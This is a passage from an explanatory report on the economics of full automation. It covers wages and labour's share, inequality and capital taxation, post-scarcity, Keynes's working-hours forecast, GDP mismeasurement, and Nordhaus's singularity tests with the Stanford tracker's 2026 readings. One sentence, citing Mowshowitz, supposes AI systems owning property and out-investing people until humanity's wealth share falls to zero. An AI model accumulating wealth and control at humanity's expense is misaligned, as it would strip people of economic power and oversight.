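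Labour's share of income is then at most people's share of the economy's total computing power, counting each worker as c units. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second. At the lower figure, the AI chips in use in November 2026 could replace about 77 million people, or 1% of the world's population, so people would still earn nearly all the income. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match 8 billion people after about five years, and labour's share would drop below 1% roughly five years after that. At the upper figure, each date would come about seven years later. The labour share could therefore barely move at first and then fall quickly.

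Wages could still rise if AI also did scientific research. In Restrepo's extension of the model, technology multiplies the output of both people and computers and grows at 1/β times the growth rate of computing power. If β were 3 and computing power grew by 30% a year, output would grow by 40% a year. The equations imply that wages would grow by 10% a year, even as labour's share went to zero.

### Whether workers as a group must gain

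Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced as they used to. They would earn their old wages. If the AI economy paid less than that, moving to the zone would raise total output. But a competitive economy has already used every such opportunity, so wages outside the zone must be at least as high as those inside it.

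The argument is consistent with the falling wages in the robot example because it starts from an economy in which labour is the only input. Workers in the robot example relied on equipment, and a zone without robots would have to rent that equipment at the higher return that robots now earn. Restrepo acknowledges the same problem with land and other scarce resources. In that case, total income from wages and these resources would still rise, but workers who owned no such resources could lose.

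*Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's work by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), considers the gain to workers much less certain. Today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with one that has no automation does not show whether the remaining automation would help workers. The commentary cites evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. Great wealth could also give the owners of AI enough political power to change the rules, so that workers no longer earn what they contribute.

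They also object that Restrepo's function combines two steps, turning work into goods and services and then turning these into consumer welfare. Doubling every input might double the quantity of goods without doubling welfare, because people change what they buy as they grow richer, some wants can be fully satisfied, and positional goods cannot become plentiful for everyone. Restrepo's result that output grows in step with computing power may therefore hold for production but not for living standards.

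The limit on wages also depends on consumers accepting computers as substitutes for people. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which audiences value because people are competing. No amount of computing power would provide the same service, so athletes could earn more than Restrepo's limit. Growth would not suffer if machines did enough of the other work.

They also doubt that computing power will keep growing exponentially, because processor performance per dollar has improved more slowly in recent decades. Total capacity has kept growing mainly because companies spend more on chips each year. The wage limit could therefore remain irrelevant for a long time in work that needs a lot of computation.

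The path to that limit depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo finds that firms first automate the tasks that need the least of it, and total wages rise smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Workers whose tasks remain can earn a large premium for a time, but their pay drops suddenly when firms automate the last task they have the skills to do.

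### How full automation could widen inequality

Even if wages rose, nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of capital. In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past. As long as machines need workers, accumulating capital lowers the return on it and raises wages, which counteracts the growth in inequality. Full automation would remove this effect.

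The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from zero, when everyone has the same amount, to one, when a single person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everybody owned the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, US income inequality would rise to about 0.75, above the highest national figure on record (0.63, in South Africa in 2014).

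The mix of assets people actually own would push inequality higher. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. Ownership of new private companies is even more concentrated. Private companies of all ages held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

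Differences in saving would then produce growing gaps in wealth. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn a 20% annual return on it, but one reinvests 80% of its income and the other 60%. The first family is almost six times as rich as the second after 50 years, and 33 times as rich after 100. The second family still has 289 times its original wealth after 50 years. A family that starts with no capital and has no wages to save stays at zero.

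Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They admit that the tax would lower the saving rate, which reduces long-run growth when capital accumulation drives it. Capital could also escape the tax more easily than today. If an investor with capital in two countries sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return.

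### Whether capital's share would reach 100%

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replies that capital's rising share of income need not approach 100%. People stop accumulating capital once its return no longer covers depreciation and the reward they require for waiting. AI hardware depreciates quickly because rapid progress makes it obsolete. If it loses 30% of its value each year and savers require a 3% return, capital must earn more than 33% a year for accumulation to continue, however much of it already exists. Once the return falls to that level, accumulation stops, perhaps when capital's share is 70% or 80% and labour still matters.

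This objection is strong if technology stops improving. In the earlier example with σ = 2, output per unit of capital eventually falls to 11% of its starting level, too little to cover even ordinary depreciation. The objection is weaker if machines keep improving, because steady progress adds a roughly constant percentage to the cost of obsolescence but raises the output of each new machine without limit. The return therefore eventually passes the 33% threshold, unless land or another resource becomes scarce. Albrecht's intermediate stage could still last for decades.

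Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt workers during this stage. Suppose savers require a 5% return after tax, 5% of capital wears out each year, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, and capital's share of income is one third. A 50% tax on net returns raises the required return before tax from 5% to 10%. People hold less capital, and wages eventually fall by 18%. If output was originally 100, workers lose 12 units of wages and the tax raises only 9, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

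The result does not hold under full automation. Once machines are perfect substitutes for labour, the wage no longer depends on how much capital there is, so a tax slows growth without lowering wages. The tax that Trammell and Patel propose could therefore harm workers if governments introduced it too early, but it could become a main source of support for them later.

### When automation no longer needs workers' savings

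While people still earn wages, they can save part of them and become owners of capital. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when investors stop needing those savings. Their model distinguishes ordinary capital from artificial labour, which does the work of people but can be owned and multiplied by investors. Automation reaches "breakaway" when savings from the income these two inputs earn are enough to maintain all the equipment and pay for further automation.

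Suppose output is 100, of which ordinary capital earns 33, artificial labour 20 and workers 47. Owners receive the first two amounts and save 40% of them, or 21.2. If continued automation costs 22 a year, they still need some of the workers' savings to fund it. Now suppose artificial labour takes over more tasks and its share of income rises from 20% to 30% at the workers' expense. Even if output falls to 95 as a result, owners save 23.9 and can pay for automation without the workers' savings. Breakaway can therefore come from a shift of income towards owners, even if the economy becomes less productive.

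More artificial labour always increases the savings available without workers but does not always reduce wages. If ordinary capital is fixed, total wages rise when the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below 1/α, which is three when α is one third. If ordinary capital grows in step with artificial labour, wages rise at any finite elasticity, consistent with Trammell and Korinek's result for imperfect substitutes.

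Total wages may still vanish as machines take over the last tasks. Edhan and Hellman assume that a job needs a person until machines can do all of its core tasks. If each job has ten core tasks assigned at random, people still fill 65% of jobs when machines can do 90% of tasks, but fewer than 10% when machines can do 99%. The number of jobs and total wages then shrink together, so the remaining jobs can pay well even when most people have none. Statistics on average pay per job might therefore not show the decline.

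Breakaway means that owners no longer depend on workers, though workers could still invest by buying shares. In the model, investors who find outside finance costly may reduce their reliance on it early because they expect wages to fall. The results follow from assumed saving rates that differ only by source of income, and Edhan and Hellman do not estimate when breakaway might occur. The model suggests that people without capital may have the best chance of acquiring some through saving while wages are still high.

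### People with neither wages nor capital

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, doubts that ownership would matter much. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that if robots can do everything, everyone can have every material good, no matter who owns the robots. He also expects ideas about property to change in such a world and people to keep paying for human company and work, a possibility the next section examines.

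The models do not support the first of these claims. Replacing labour makes goods cheap, but the goods still have a price because the robots, energy and land used to make them have other uses. A robot that grows food, for example, could be building another robot instead. A person with no income cannot buy even cheap food, and would need a gift, a public payment or a share in the capital to benefit from the abundance.

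In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but doubts the assumptions. The two assume that people rather than AI systems will own the capital, and that governments will be able to protect property and collect taxes. If AI systems could own property and invest better than people, humanity's share of wealth could also go to zero, and redistribution among people would not prevent that.

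If people do stay in control, Zvi thinks a very small tax could support everyone. If output grew 15% a year, it would reach 20 times its present level in about 21 years. A tax that collected 5% of it would then pay everyone today's average income, if the population stayed the same. Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources, which account for about 5% of income, could not keep inequality from growing. On these figures, however, it could come close to preventing poverty. It is harder to know whether those in power would choose to pay when they no longer needed anyone's work or savings.

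The form of the payment would also matter in a fast-growing economy. A fixed universal basic income that starts at 15% of average income would be less than 1% of average income after 20 years of 15% annual growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares it with universal basic capital, which would give each person a share in the capital stock that they could not sell. This share would grow automatically with the economy. A basic income that rises with capital income and is funded by a capital tax would have a similar effect on incomes. However, it would leave ownership concentrated, and the owners would have reason to avoid the tax and lobby against increases.

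Both policies have to target chips, robots and other physical capital. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, AI software can be copied onto any available hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input and eventually earns nearly all the income. A tax on the use of AI models could reduce inequality at first but would later raise almost no revenue.

A national scheme can share out only the income the country can tax. If foreigners own a country's machines, the income goes elsewhere, so the result for its people could be much the same as if autonomous AI systems owned the machines. Poor countries have caught up in recent decades by combining imported equipment with plentiful labour, but Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end this process. Each country's income would then depend mainly on the capital it already had, so people in the poorest countries would need transfers from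 abroad, which are harder to secure than redistribution at home.

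## Whether abundance would end scarcity

Even if everyone owned a share of the machines, people could still want things that machines cannot make more of. Keynes allowed for this in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* when he distinguished absolute needs from the desire to be superior to others, which grows as the general standard of living rises.

### Three versions of post-scarcity

Keynes's distinction helps to separate three different claims:

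- Basic post-scarcity: everyone can meet basic needs, such as food, shelter and medicine, at trivial cost.
- Material post-scarcity: most produced goods are almost free.
- Complete post-scarcity: nobody has an unmet want.

The world may already have the capacity for basic post-scarcity in food. *Exploring Post-Scarcity*, by Millard and Cornforth, cites a United Nations statement that there is enough food for 10 billion people. It adds that everyone could have enough staple food, but not lobster every day. But people still go hungry, so income and ownership matter here too.

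Land in a favoured place would stay scarce. Suppose 1,000 houses overlook a bay and 100,000 households would like to live in one. If every household became ten times richer, the houses would cost about ten times as much and 99,000 households would still have to live elsewhere. Basic and material post-scarcity would still be possible, because the view is not a necessity and the bay is not a produced good. Complete post-scarcity would require the other households to lose interest or accept a substitute, such as a convincing simulation.

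Status is the clearest positional good, meaning a good that people value because others have less of it. Only one person in a group can be the richest, however much everyone owns. People can belong to several groups and rank highly in one of them, which makes status less scarce than a single ranking would suggest, but the top place in each group remains scarce.

Human attention is limited too. Every hour of undivided attention one person receives is an hour somebody else gives, so on average people cannot receive more than they give. Machines could provide company and care to anyone willing to accept it from them. But if patients or small children needed human care, even basic post-scarcity would depend on human labour.

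Time sets a similar limit. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has 112 waking hours a week, enough to watch 56 two-hour films. Access to a million free films would give that person a better choice, but they could still watch only 56 a week.

Complete post-scarcity could also come about if people wanted less. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI systems may create or narrow the wants they satisfy. A system that persuaded everyone to want only what it could supply would leave no want unmet, even if nobody was better off. Ruan proposes judging something's economic value by how much it helps people and communities flourish. This is a moral standard without a formal model, so it could help people evaluate an abundant economy but not predict its prices or growth.

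### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes expected people to work much less once their absolute needs were satisfied. He suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly because most people would still need some work to be content. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) compares the forecast with British data.

| | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes's forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, relative to 1931 | 1 | 5.2 | 4 to 8 |
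| Men's paid hours per year | 2,500 | 1,840 | 780 |
| Paid work as a share of men's waking hours from age 20 | 38.5% | 22.8% | 12% (Crafts's reconstruction) |

Keynes was right about income growth but wrong to expect a fifteen-hour working week. If income had fallen in proportion to hours, a fifteen-hour week in 2011 would still have left people with more than twice the income of 1931. People instead took most of the gain as higher consumption.

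Keynes's forecast looks more accurate when time outside paid work is measured over a whole lifetime. In 1931, a 20-year-old man could expect 4.7 years of retirement, compared with 16.4 in 2011. His expected hours outside paid work rose by 58%, slightly more than the 53% that Crafts infers from Keynes's forecast and the population projections of the 1930s. But much of this increase came from longer lives, and some went into housework. The share of waking hours spent on paid work is a better test, and by 2011 it had fallen about 60% of the way to the forecast level. Crafts adds that a longer retirement requires more savings, which gives people a reason to work long hours beforehand.

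Freeman, in *Why Do We Work More than Keynes Expected?*, emphasises that higher wages have two opposing effects on working hours. They make people richer, which lets them take more leisure, but they also raise the income people lose by taking an hour off. Keynes expected the first effect to dominate. Freeman argues that inequality strengthens the second, because a promotion is worth more when pay differs widely. Employed Americans worked about 30% more hours than employed French and Germans, although the United States was already richer per person. Many people also value work for its own sake, and unemployment makes them unhappier than the loss of income alone would.

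Full automation could change the balance between the income and substitution effects. If people received most of their income from capital while wages stagnated, they would grow richer without leisure becoming more expensive. Twentieth-century working hours are therefore weak evidence that people in such an economy would keep working as much.

### How satiation enters a model

The formula used earlier for wants that people can satisfy, u = 1 − e^(−c), puts an upper limit on satisfaction. People reach 63% of that limit when consumption (c) is 1 and more than 99% when it is 5. If consumption grew by 30% a year, it would rise from 1 to 5 in just over six years. All later growth, however fast, would raise satisfaction by less than 1% in total.

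People might instead choose more leisure, in which case output itself would stop growing. Suppose that every hour of work costs the same amount of satisfaction, v. People then work until the last hour's pay is worth exactly that much to them:

w · e^(−wh) = v, which gives c = wh = ln(w/v)

Here w is the hourly wage and h is hours worked. The table shows the result for people who start at c = 2 and choose a 40-hour week.

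| Wage, relative to the start | Weekly hours | Consumption, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 27 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

If technology raises wages at a steady rate, consumption rises by only a fixed amount each year, so its growth rate falls towards zero. People take nearly all the benefit of better technology as free time.

A fivefold rise in wages would cut the week in the example from 40 hours to 14, which is close to what Keynes expected. But when income actually rose fivefold, the average working week for British men, spread over the whole year, fell only from 48 hours to 35.

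### New kinds of goods

The model goes wrong partly because it assumes that no new goods are invented. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of Nathan Rothschild, an enormously rich banker who died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods available then could not have saved him, but an antibiotic might have.

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a medieval society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably have concluded that satisfaction approaches a limit as consumption rises. That limit would have held as long as horses were the only good, but later inventions raised it.

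*New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy* uses this idea to explain why most Americans worked in agriculture in 1800 and hardly any did in 2000. It shows, without assuming that people already had all the food they wanted, that new consumer goods can draw spending and workers away from farming.

New goods also weaken the argument that satiated people would stop saving. According to an abstract of Trammell's work in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), people may value extra consumption very little today and still save a lot, because future products will give them more to spend their savings on.

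However, meeting new wants may not raise ordinary consumption. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, shows that the value people place on staying alive can rise faster than their consumption. They then prefer safer technology and better medicine to more goods, and the best rate of consumption growth may be far below the feasible rate, in some cases zero. Growth in ordinary goods could therefore stop while people still wanted safer and longer lives.

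### The case for human services

If machine-made goods become abundant, people may spend most of their money on what only other people can provide. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that customers value more because a person was involved.

Fortune (2026) reports that Imas sees Starbucks as an example, since it is hiring more baristas after years of cutting staff and automating. Starbucks also brought back ceramic mugs and comfortable seats, so the example does not show how much customers value the baristas themselves.

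An experiment that Imas described in a 2026 interview with Patel gives more direct evidence. Participants offered real money for an art print made by either a person or AI. They offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it. When they learned that there would be 500 copies, their offers for the human-made print fell a lot, while offers for the AI-made one did not change. Imas concludes that buyers pay for a connection with the artist. If so, human services could keep their value when machines make everything else plentiful, but mass production would remove much of the premium for human work.

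The relational sector could include more than performers and artists. In Imas's example, machines do all of a doctor's work except explaining the diagnosis and supporting the patient. If patients pay more for a person to do those things, the job survives. Nobody yet knows how many jobs are like this, and Imas says economists lack the data on what customers would pay to keep a person involved.

### When labour would keep its share

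Trammell gives a condition for labour's share of income to survive even after machines can do everything a person can. A good's price is proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit provides. If the quantity of human services and the value of one more unit of them are both fixed, labour's share depends on how quickly the value of an extra machine-made good falls as their quantity grows. If that value falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles, total spending on machine-made goods shrinks relative to spending on human services. The table assumes that spending is initially divided equally between the two and that the quantity of machine-made goods then increases a hundredfold.

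| Fall in the value of an extra unit with each doubling | Labour's share after the increase |
|---|---|
| 29% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 91% |

If there is a limit to how much satisfaction machine-made goods can give, the value of an additional unit eventually falls by more than half each time their quantity doubles. Even a mild preference for human services could then raise labour's share of income towards 100%. Human services may also be a luxury that poor people do without and rich people spend much of their money on. But a high labour share would not necessarily help most workers, since a few star performers might earn nearly all of it.

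History offers little evidence about whether the condition will hold. Labour's share has stayed high mainly because production needed workers, whether or not customers cared that people did the work. Trammell told Patel that even in American computers and electronics, capital earns only about half of the value when you count the whole supply chain. By contrast, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

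New goods are Trammell's main reason for expecting labour's share to fall anyway. He adds them to his earlier formula:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is again machine-made goods and L is human services, while N rises as new goods raise the limit on satisfaction. With K and N both at 10 and L at 1, labour's share is 9%. If K rises to 100 and N stays at 10 because nobody invents new goods, labour's share rises to 99%. If N also rises to 100, labour's share falls to 1%.

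To keep labour's share at 9%, N would have to triple during the first tenfold increase in K, rise sixfold during the second and sevenfold during the third. New goods must therefore raise the limit almost as fast as capital accumulates, which is demanding if ideas get harder to find. Trammell replies that more capital would then go into research, so the income would still go to capital rather than labour.

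The evidence so far mostly supports Trammell. Singers still earn a negligible share of income, though a medieval Mongolian economist might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on singers. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today as rival drinks multiplied. A 2023 study by Hubmer, which Trammell cites, found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods, yet labour's share of income has fallen because technology made capital more useful. None of these cases tests a world in which workers' only remaining advantage is being human. Chess offers some evidence about that world, since people spend more to watch human players than to watch stronger computer programs.

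Human services also take up the customer's time. If L is the fraction of time someone spends on them, Trammell's formula becomes

u = (1 − L) · N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Once N(1 − e^(−K)) is above one, people do best to spend no time on human services, even free ones. People already turn down free entertainment when they have something better to do. The objection is weaker for services that take the same time whether a person or a machine provides them, such as explaining a diagnosis. The outcome then depends on whether patients prefer a human doctor to a machine that may explain it better.

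Other scarce things could also reduce labour's share of income. Natural beaches and historical artefacts are as hard to multiply as people. Their owners would gain along with workers, so labour's share could settle well below one without falling to zero.

Military equipment, legal services and marketing are different because machines can produce more of them without making them less useful to each buyer. A buyer benefits from having more of them than a rival does. If that benefit depends on the buyer's share of the total supply, doubling the supply halves the value of each unit, and total spending stays constant. If the largest army always wins, an extra unit keeps its value and military spending can grow without limit.

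Rich people who compete for status might initially bid up the price of human services. But some would compete to own the most capital. They would save more than the others and eventually hold most of the wealth. In principle, two such rivals could drive labour's share of income to zero.

### Real GDP when goods become nearly free

A shift in spending also changes measured economic growth. Real GDP growth is an average of each good's growth, weighted by its current share of spending, so a good that becomes nearly free counts for very little, however fast its quantity grows.

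Suppose an economy spends half its income on manufactured goods, whose output grows by 3% a year, and half on human services, whose output grows by 1%, so measured growth is 2%. Automation then raises the growth of manufactured output to 15%, but every time the quantity of goods doubles, spending on them halves relative to spending on services.

| Years after automation | Manufactured goods, relative to the start | Their share of spending | Measured growth |
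|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 4 | 20% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 16 | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 1,084 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Within 20 years, measured growth is lower than it was before automation. After 50 years, output of manufactured goods has increased more than a thousandfold, but real GDP is only 3.1 times its starting level. If manufactured output had kept growing by 3% a year, real GDP would have reached 2.3 times its starting level. Valuing everything at the original prices would give a 543-fold increase in GDP, while using the final prices would give only a 1.6-fold increase.

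As with weak links in production, the slow-growing good limits measured growth, but here the cause is what people want to buy. Low measured growth is partly justified in this example, because people already have nearly all the manufactured goods they want, so a thousandfold increase is worth little to them.

Real GDP can be much more misleading when new goods appear. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes an economy that produces only food and grows by 5% a year. Somebody then invents string quartets, whose quantity grows by 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, spending shifts to music and measured growth falls towards 1%, even though people have no less food than before and now have music too. If the quartets later disappeared, real GDP would fall and end up lower than if they had never existed.

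In another of Trammell's examples, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet measured growth stays constant. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* are already close to this, but readers spend their money on newer books. Conversely, a government could raise measured growth by banning slow-growing goods such as live performances, which would make people worse off.

Real GDP tracks welfare reliably only if everyone has the same tastes and divides spending in the same proportions at every income. Trammell notes that it still works well for comparing countries at one date or nearby years, when the available goods are similar. It is a much poorer guide to which of two technological futures would be better. Partly for this reason, he gives only about even odds that measured growth will ever exceed ten times its present rate, even though he thinks machines will probably automate everything.

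Trammell and Jones propose to measure welfare through the value of a statistical life, which comes from the money people accept in return for small risks of death. If workers require $1,000 to accept a one in 10,000 risk, the value is $10 million. It equals the satisfaction people expect from the rest of their lives, divided by the satisfaction that one more dollar would bring. The growth of lifetime satisfaction is therefore

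g_V = g_VSL − (r − δ)

Here g_VSL is the growth rate of the value of a statistical life, r is the interest rate and δ is the discount rate. The last two terms show how quickly an extra dollar loses value to savers.

By this method, lifetime satisfaction in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling by conventional calculations. But if the correct interest rate were four percentage points higher, satisfaction would have fallen by more than half, because four points a year compound to a factor of about 25 over 80 years. The method avoids the problem of new goods but is not yet precise enough to replace GDP.

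Other welfare estimates vary just as widely. *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy* estimates that American welfare grew by 1.5% to 10% a year between 1800 and 2000, depending on the measure. Over 200 years, those rates compound to a 20-fold improvement at the low end and about a 190 million-fold improvement at the high end.

### Whether explosive growth and satisfied wants can coexist

Basic post-scarcity is a coherent goal, and reaching it depends as much on who receives the output as on how much there is. Material post-scarcity is also coherent if it refers to the goods that exist at a given date, since those goods can all become nearly free while people spend their incomes on newer ones. Complete post-scarcity is impossible unless people stop wanting the same houses and ranks as each other.

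Explosive growth in measured GDP could not last if everyone had all the produced goods they wanted. Another unit of those goods would be worth nothing, so it would add nothing to GDP. People would instead spend their money on land, status and one another's attention, the supply of which hardly grows.

Explosive growth and satisfied demand could coexist if only some people had all they wanted. Suppose households that want nothing more account for 20% of spending and keep buying the same quantities. A few owners account for the other 80%, and their purchases of machines, research and weapons grow by 40% a year. Measured growth would be 32%, which counts as explosive, even though most people's consumption would have stopped rising.

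## What the economic data show so far

If machines are becoming able to replace workers throughout the economy, some statistics should change before growth becomes explosive. For example, capital's share of income and productivity growth should both rise. Nordhaus devised tests of such predictions for the American economy, and other economists have since looked for signs in supply chains, bond yields and company investment.

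### Nordhaus's tests

The tests follow from Nordhaus's model, in which information capital easily replaces labour. Nordhaus published the first list in 2015, with one test of consumer demand and six of production. He replaced two of the production tests in a 2017 revision, and the version published in 2021 kept the revised six.

| Statistic | Sign of a coming singularity | What Nordhaus found | 2015 result | 2017 result |
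|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts towards goods that get cheaper fastest | Shifts slightly away from them | Negative | Negative, but outside the six |
| Productivity | Grows faster and faster | TFP growth of 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, far below its 1950s peak | Negative | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive | Positive |
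| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Down 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive | Positive |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | The fall slowed from 1.5% to 0.5% a year after 2000 | Negative | Dropped |
| Wages | Grow faster and faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% to 1.1% a year after 2000 | Negative | Dropped |
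| σ between capital and labour | Above one | Close to one | Not included | Ambiguous |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rises as unmeasured improvements spread | No broad rise | Not included | Negative |

This is why summaries of the paper give different counts. In the 2015 version, five of the seven tests are negative, or four of six without the demand test, which is how Hanson counts them on Overcoming Bias. In the 2017 version, three of the six tests are negative and one is ambiguous. The same two tests are positive in both versions.

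For the demand test, Nordhaus compared price changes with spending changes for 89 categories of consumption since 1929. Spending shares tended to fall slightly in the categories where prices fell fastest, which reduced consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even if those shares had risen, the result would have pointed to faster growth rather than a singularity, because shifts in demand can raise growth only up to a limit.

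The last test in the table addresses the claim that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If computers and software were improving faster than the statistics record, the industries that use them would show unexplained productivity gains. Nordhaus found no such pattern in data up to 2014.

Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year and extended the two positive trends to estimate how far away it might be. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital's share of income is about 80%. If the share kept rising at its pace since 2000, the American economy would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. On the information-capital trend, a singularity would be more than a century away. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

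The extrapolation assumes that the trends will not accelerate, but a singularity is by definition an acceleration. The tests also depend on a model with σ above one. In the task model, automation and capital accumulation can offset each other, so capital's share could stay constant for decades while machines took over more tasks. A participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* similarly criticizes the method for relying on fairly short-term data and strong assumptions about how technology would change. The negative results are therefore better evidence that no acceleration had begun by 2014 than that none would begin before 2100.

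### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this exercise every month. Its Transformation Tracker follows 12 indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of the capital stock. The researchers dropped his other three tests. They found σ hard to estimate consistently and on time, and nobody regularly publishes estimates of the productivity growth that official accounts miss.

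They dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move in either direction. Capital might accumulate before automation raised output much, which would increase the ratio. But once machines could do most of the work, better machines would produce more per unit of capital and the ratio would fall. Nordhaus counted a falling ratio as evidence against a singularity, but the ratio could also fall during one.

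The tracker compares each indicator with what its earlier behaviour would lead one to expect:

1. The researchers fit a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allow for the tendency of unusually high or low values to persist.
2. They simulate many possible paths after 2019 on the assumption that the trend stopped in 2010, so that the indicator fluctuates around its 2010 trend value.
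3. They compare the average of the latest year of data with the simulated values. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, one from the 80th to the 95th as mild, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory. Anything else is neutral.

On 1 July 2026, the readings were as follows.

| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
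| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information processing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share along the supply chain in electronics, and the highest such share in any sector |
| Contradictory | None |

Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab see no decisive evidence of economic transformation. Their page now shows two strong, four mild and six neutral readings. Only the interest rate reading has changed since an earlier version, moving from neutral to mild.

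If nothing had changed since 2010, each of the 12 indicators would have a 20% chance of a mild or strong reading. If the indicators were also independent, six or more such readings would occur only about 2% of the time. They are not independent, because three of them measure the growing importance of software and computers in overlapping ways.

The choice of 2010 also matters because an indicator that has been rising steadily since the 1990s will eventually count as strong evidence, even if it never speeds up. This applies to both strong readings, which the researchers describe as continuing historical trends. They show that the economy has been moving slowly in the direction the models predict, but output and productivity, which measure growth directly, have not yet moved that way.

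### Capital's share along the supply chain

Two of the neutral indicators measure how close machines are to reproducing themselves without human labour. They ask how much of each dollar spent on a product eventually goes to the owners of capital, once the suppliers, their suppliers and so on are included. For industry i, this share can be written as

N_i = k_i + Σ m_ij · N_j

Here k_i is the share of industry i's sales that goes to its own capital, and m_ij is the share it spends on inputs from industry j. Suppose an electronics company pays 35 cents of each dollar of sales to its workers, 25 cents to owners of its capital and 40 cents to suppliers. If 70% of the suppliers' 40 cents ultimately goes to capital, that adds 28 cents to the 25, so the company's supply-chain capital share is 53%.

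At 100%, nobody would earn wages at any stage of production. If the product were a machine that could make more machines, the economy would have the self-replicating capital that many of the growth models require.

This could happen without any change in capital's share of national income. In the earlier example where machines build machines but people still make consumption goods, labour's share of all income stays at about 55% even though the supply-chain share for machines is already 100%.

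In July 2026, capital's share of income in electronics was flat or slightly falling, and the highest capital share in any sector was below its peak from earlier this century. This is direct evidence against the idea that machine production is already close to running without people. But the measure is informative only for industries that make productive equipment. An apartment block, for example, also pays most of its revenue to its owners, but it cannot be used to produce more housing. Monopoly profits also count as capital income, so the share could rise at a chipmaker with few competitors even without further automation.

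### How easily capital has replaced labour so far

Nordhaus considered σ the most important number for judging whether a singularity was possible, but his own data could not reliably distinguish σ from 1. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, published after his revision, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of σ from 121 studies. The estimates averaged 0.9, but the average fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias, for some studies' reliance on differences between countries, and for the omission in some studies of the equation that links the amount of capital to its return.

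The correction makes a large difference. If capital starts with a third of income and everything else stays fixed, unlimited capital could raise output 38-fold at σ = 0.9 but by only 19% at σ = 0.3. At the lower value, the result of Nordhaus's test would be clearly negative rather than ambiguous.

Piketty and Zucman dissent, arguing that σ is above one because capital has grown relative to income in rich countries while its share of income has also risen. If σ were below one and technology had not changed, more abundant capital should have earned a smaller share. But automation can raise capital's share at any σ by giving machines more tasks. Nordhaus also notes that some economists attribute much of the measured rise to housing or to errors in the data. Piketty and Zucman's evidence therefore shows that capital has gained income, but not that it easily replaces labour.

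All these estimates describe how firms responded to changes in wages and the cost of capital with the technology they had at the time. Even if accurate, they could be a poor guide to what firms would do with machines that can perform every task. In the earlier model of expensive robots, σ jumps from one to infinity once robots become profitable. Even with a century of data from before the jump, economists would have had no reason to expect it.

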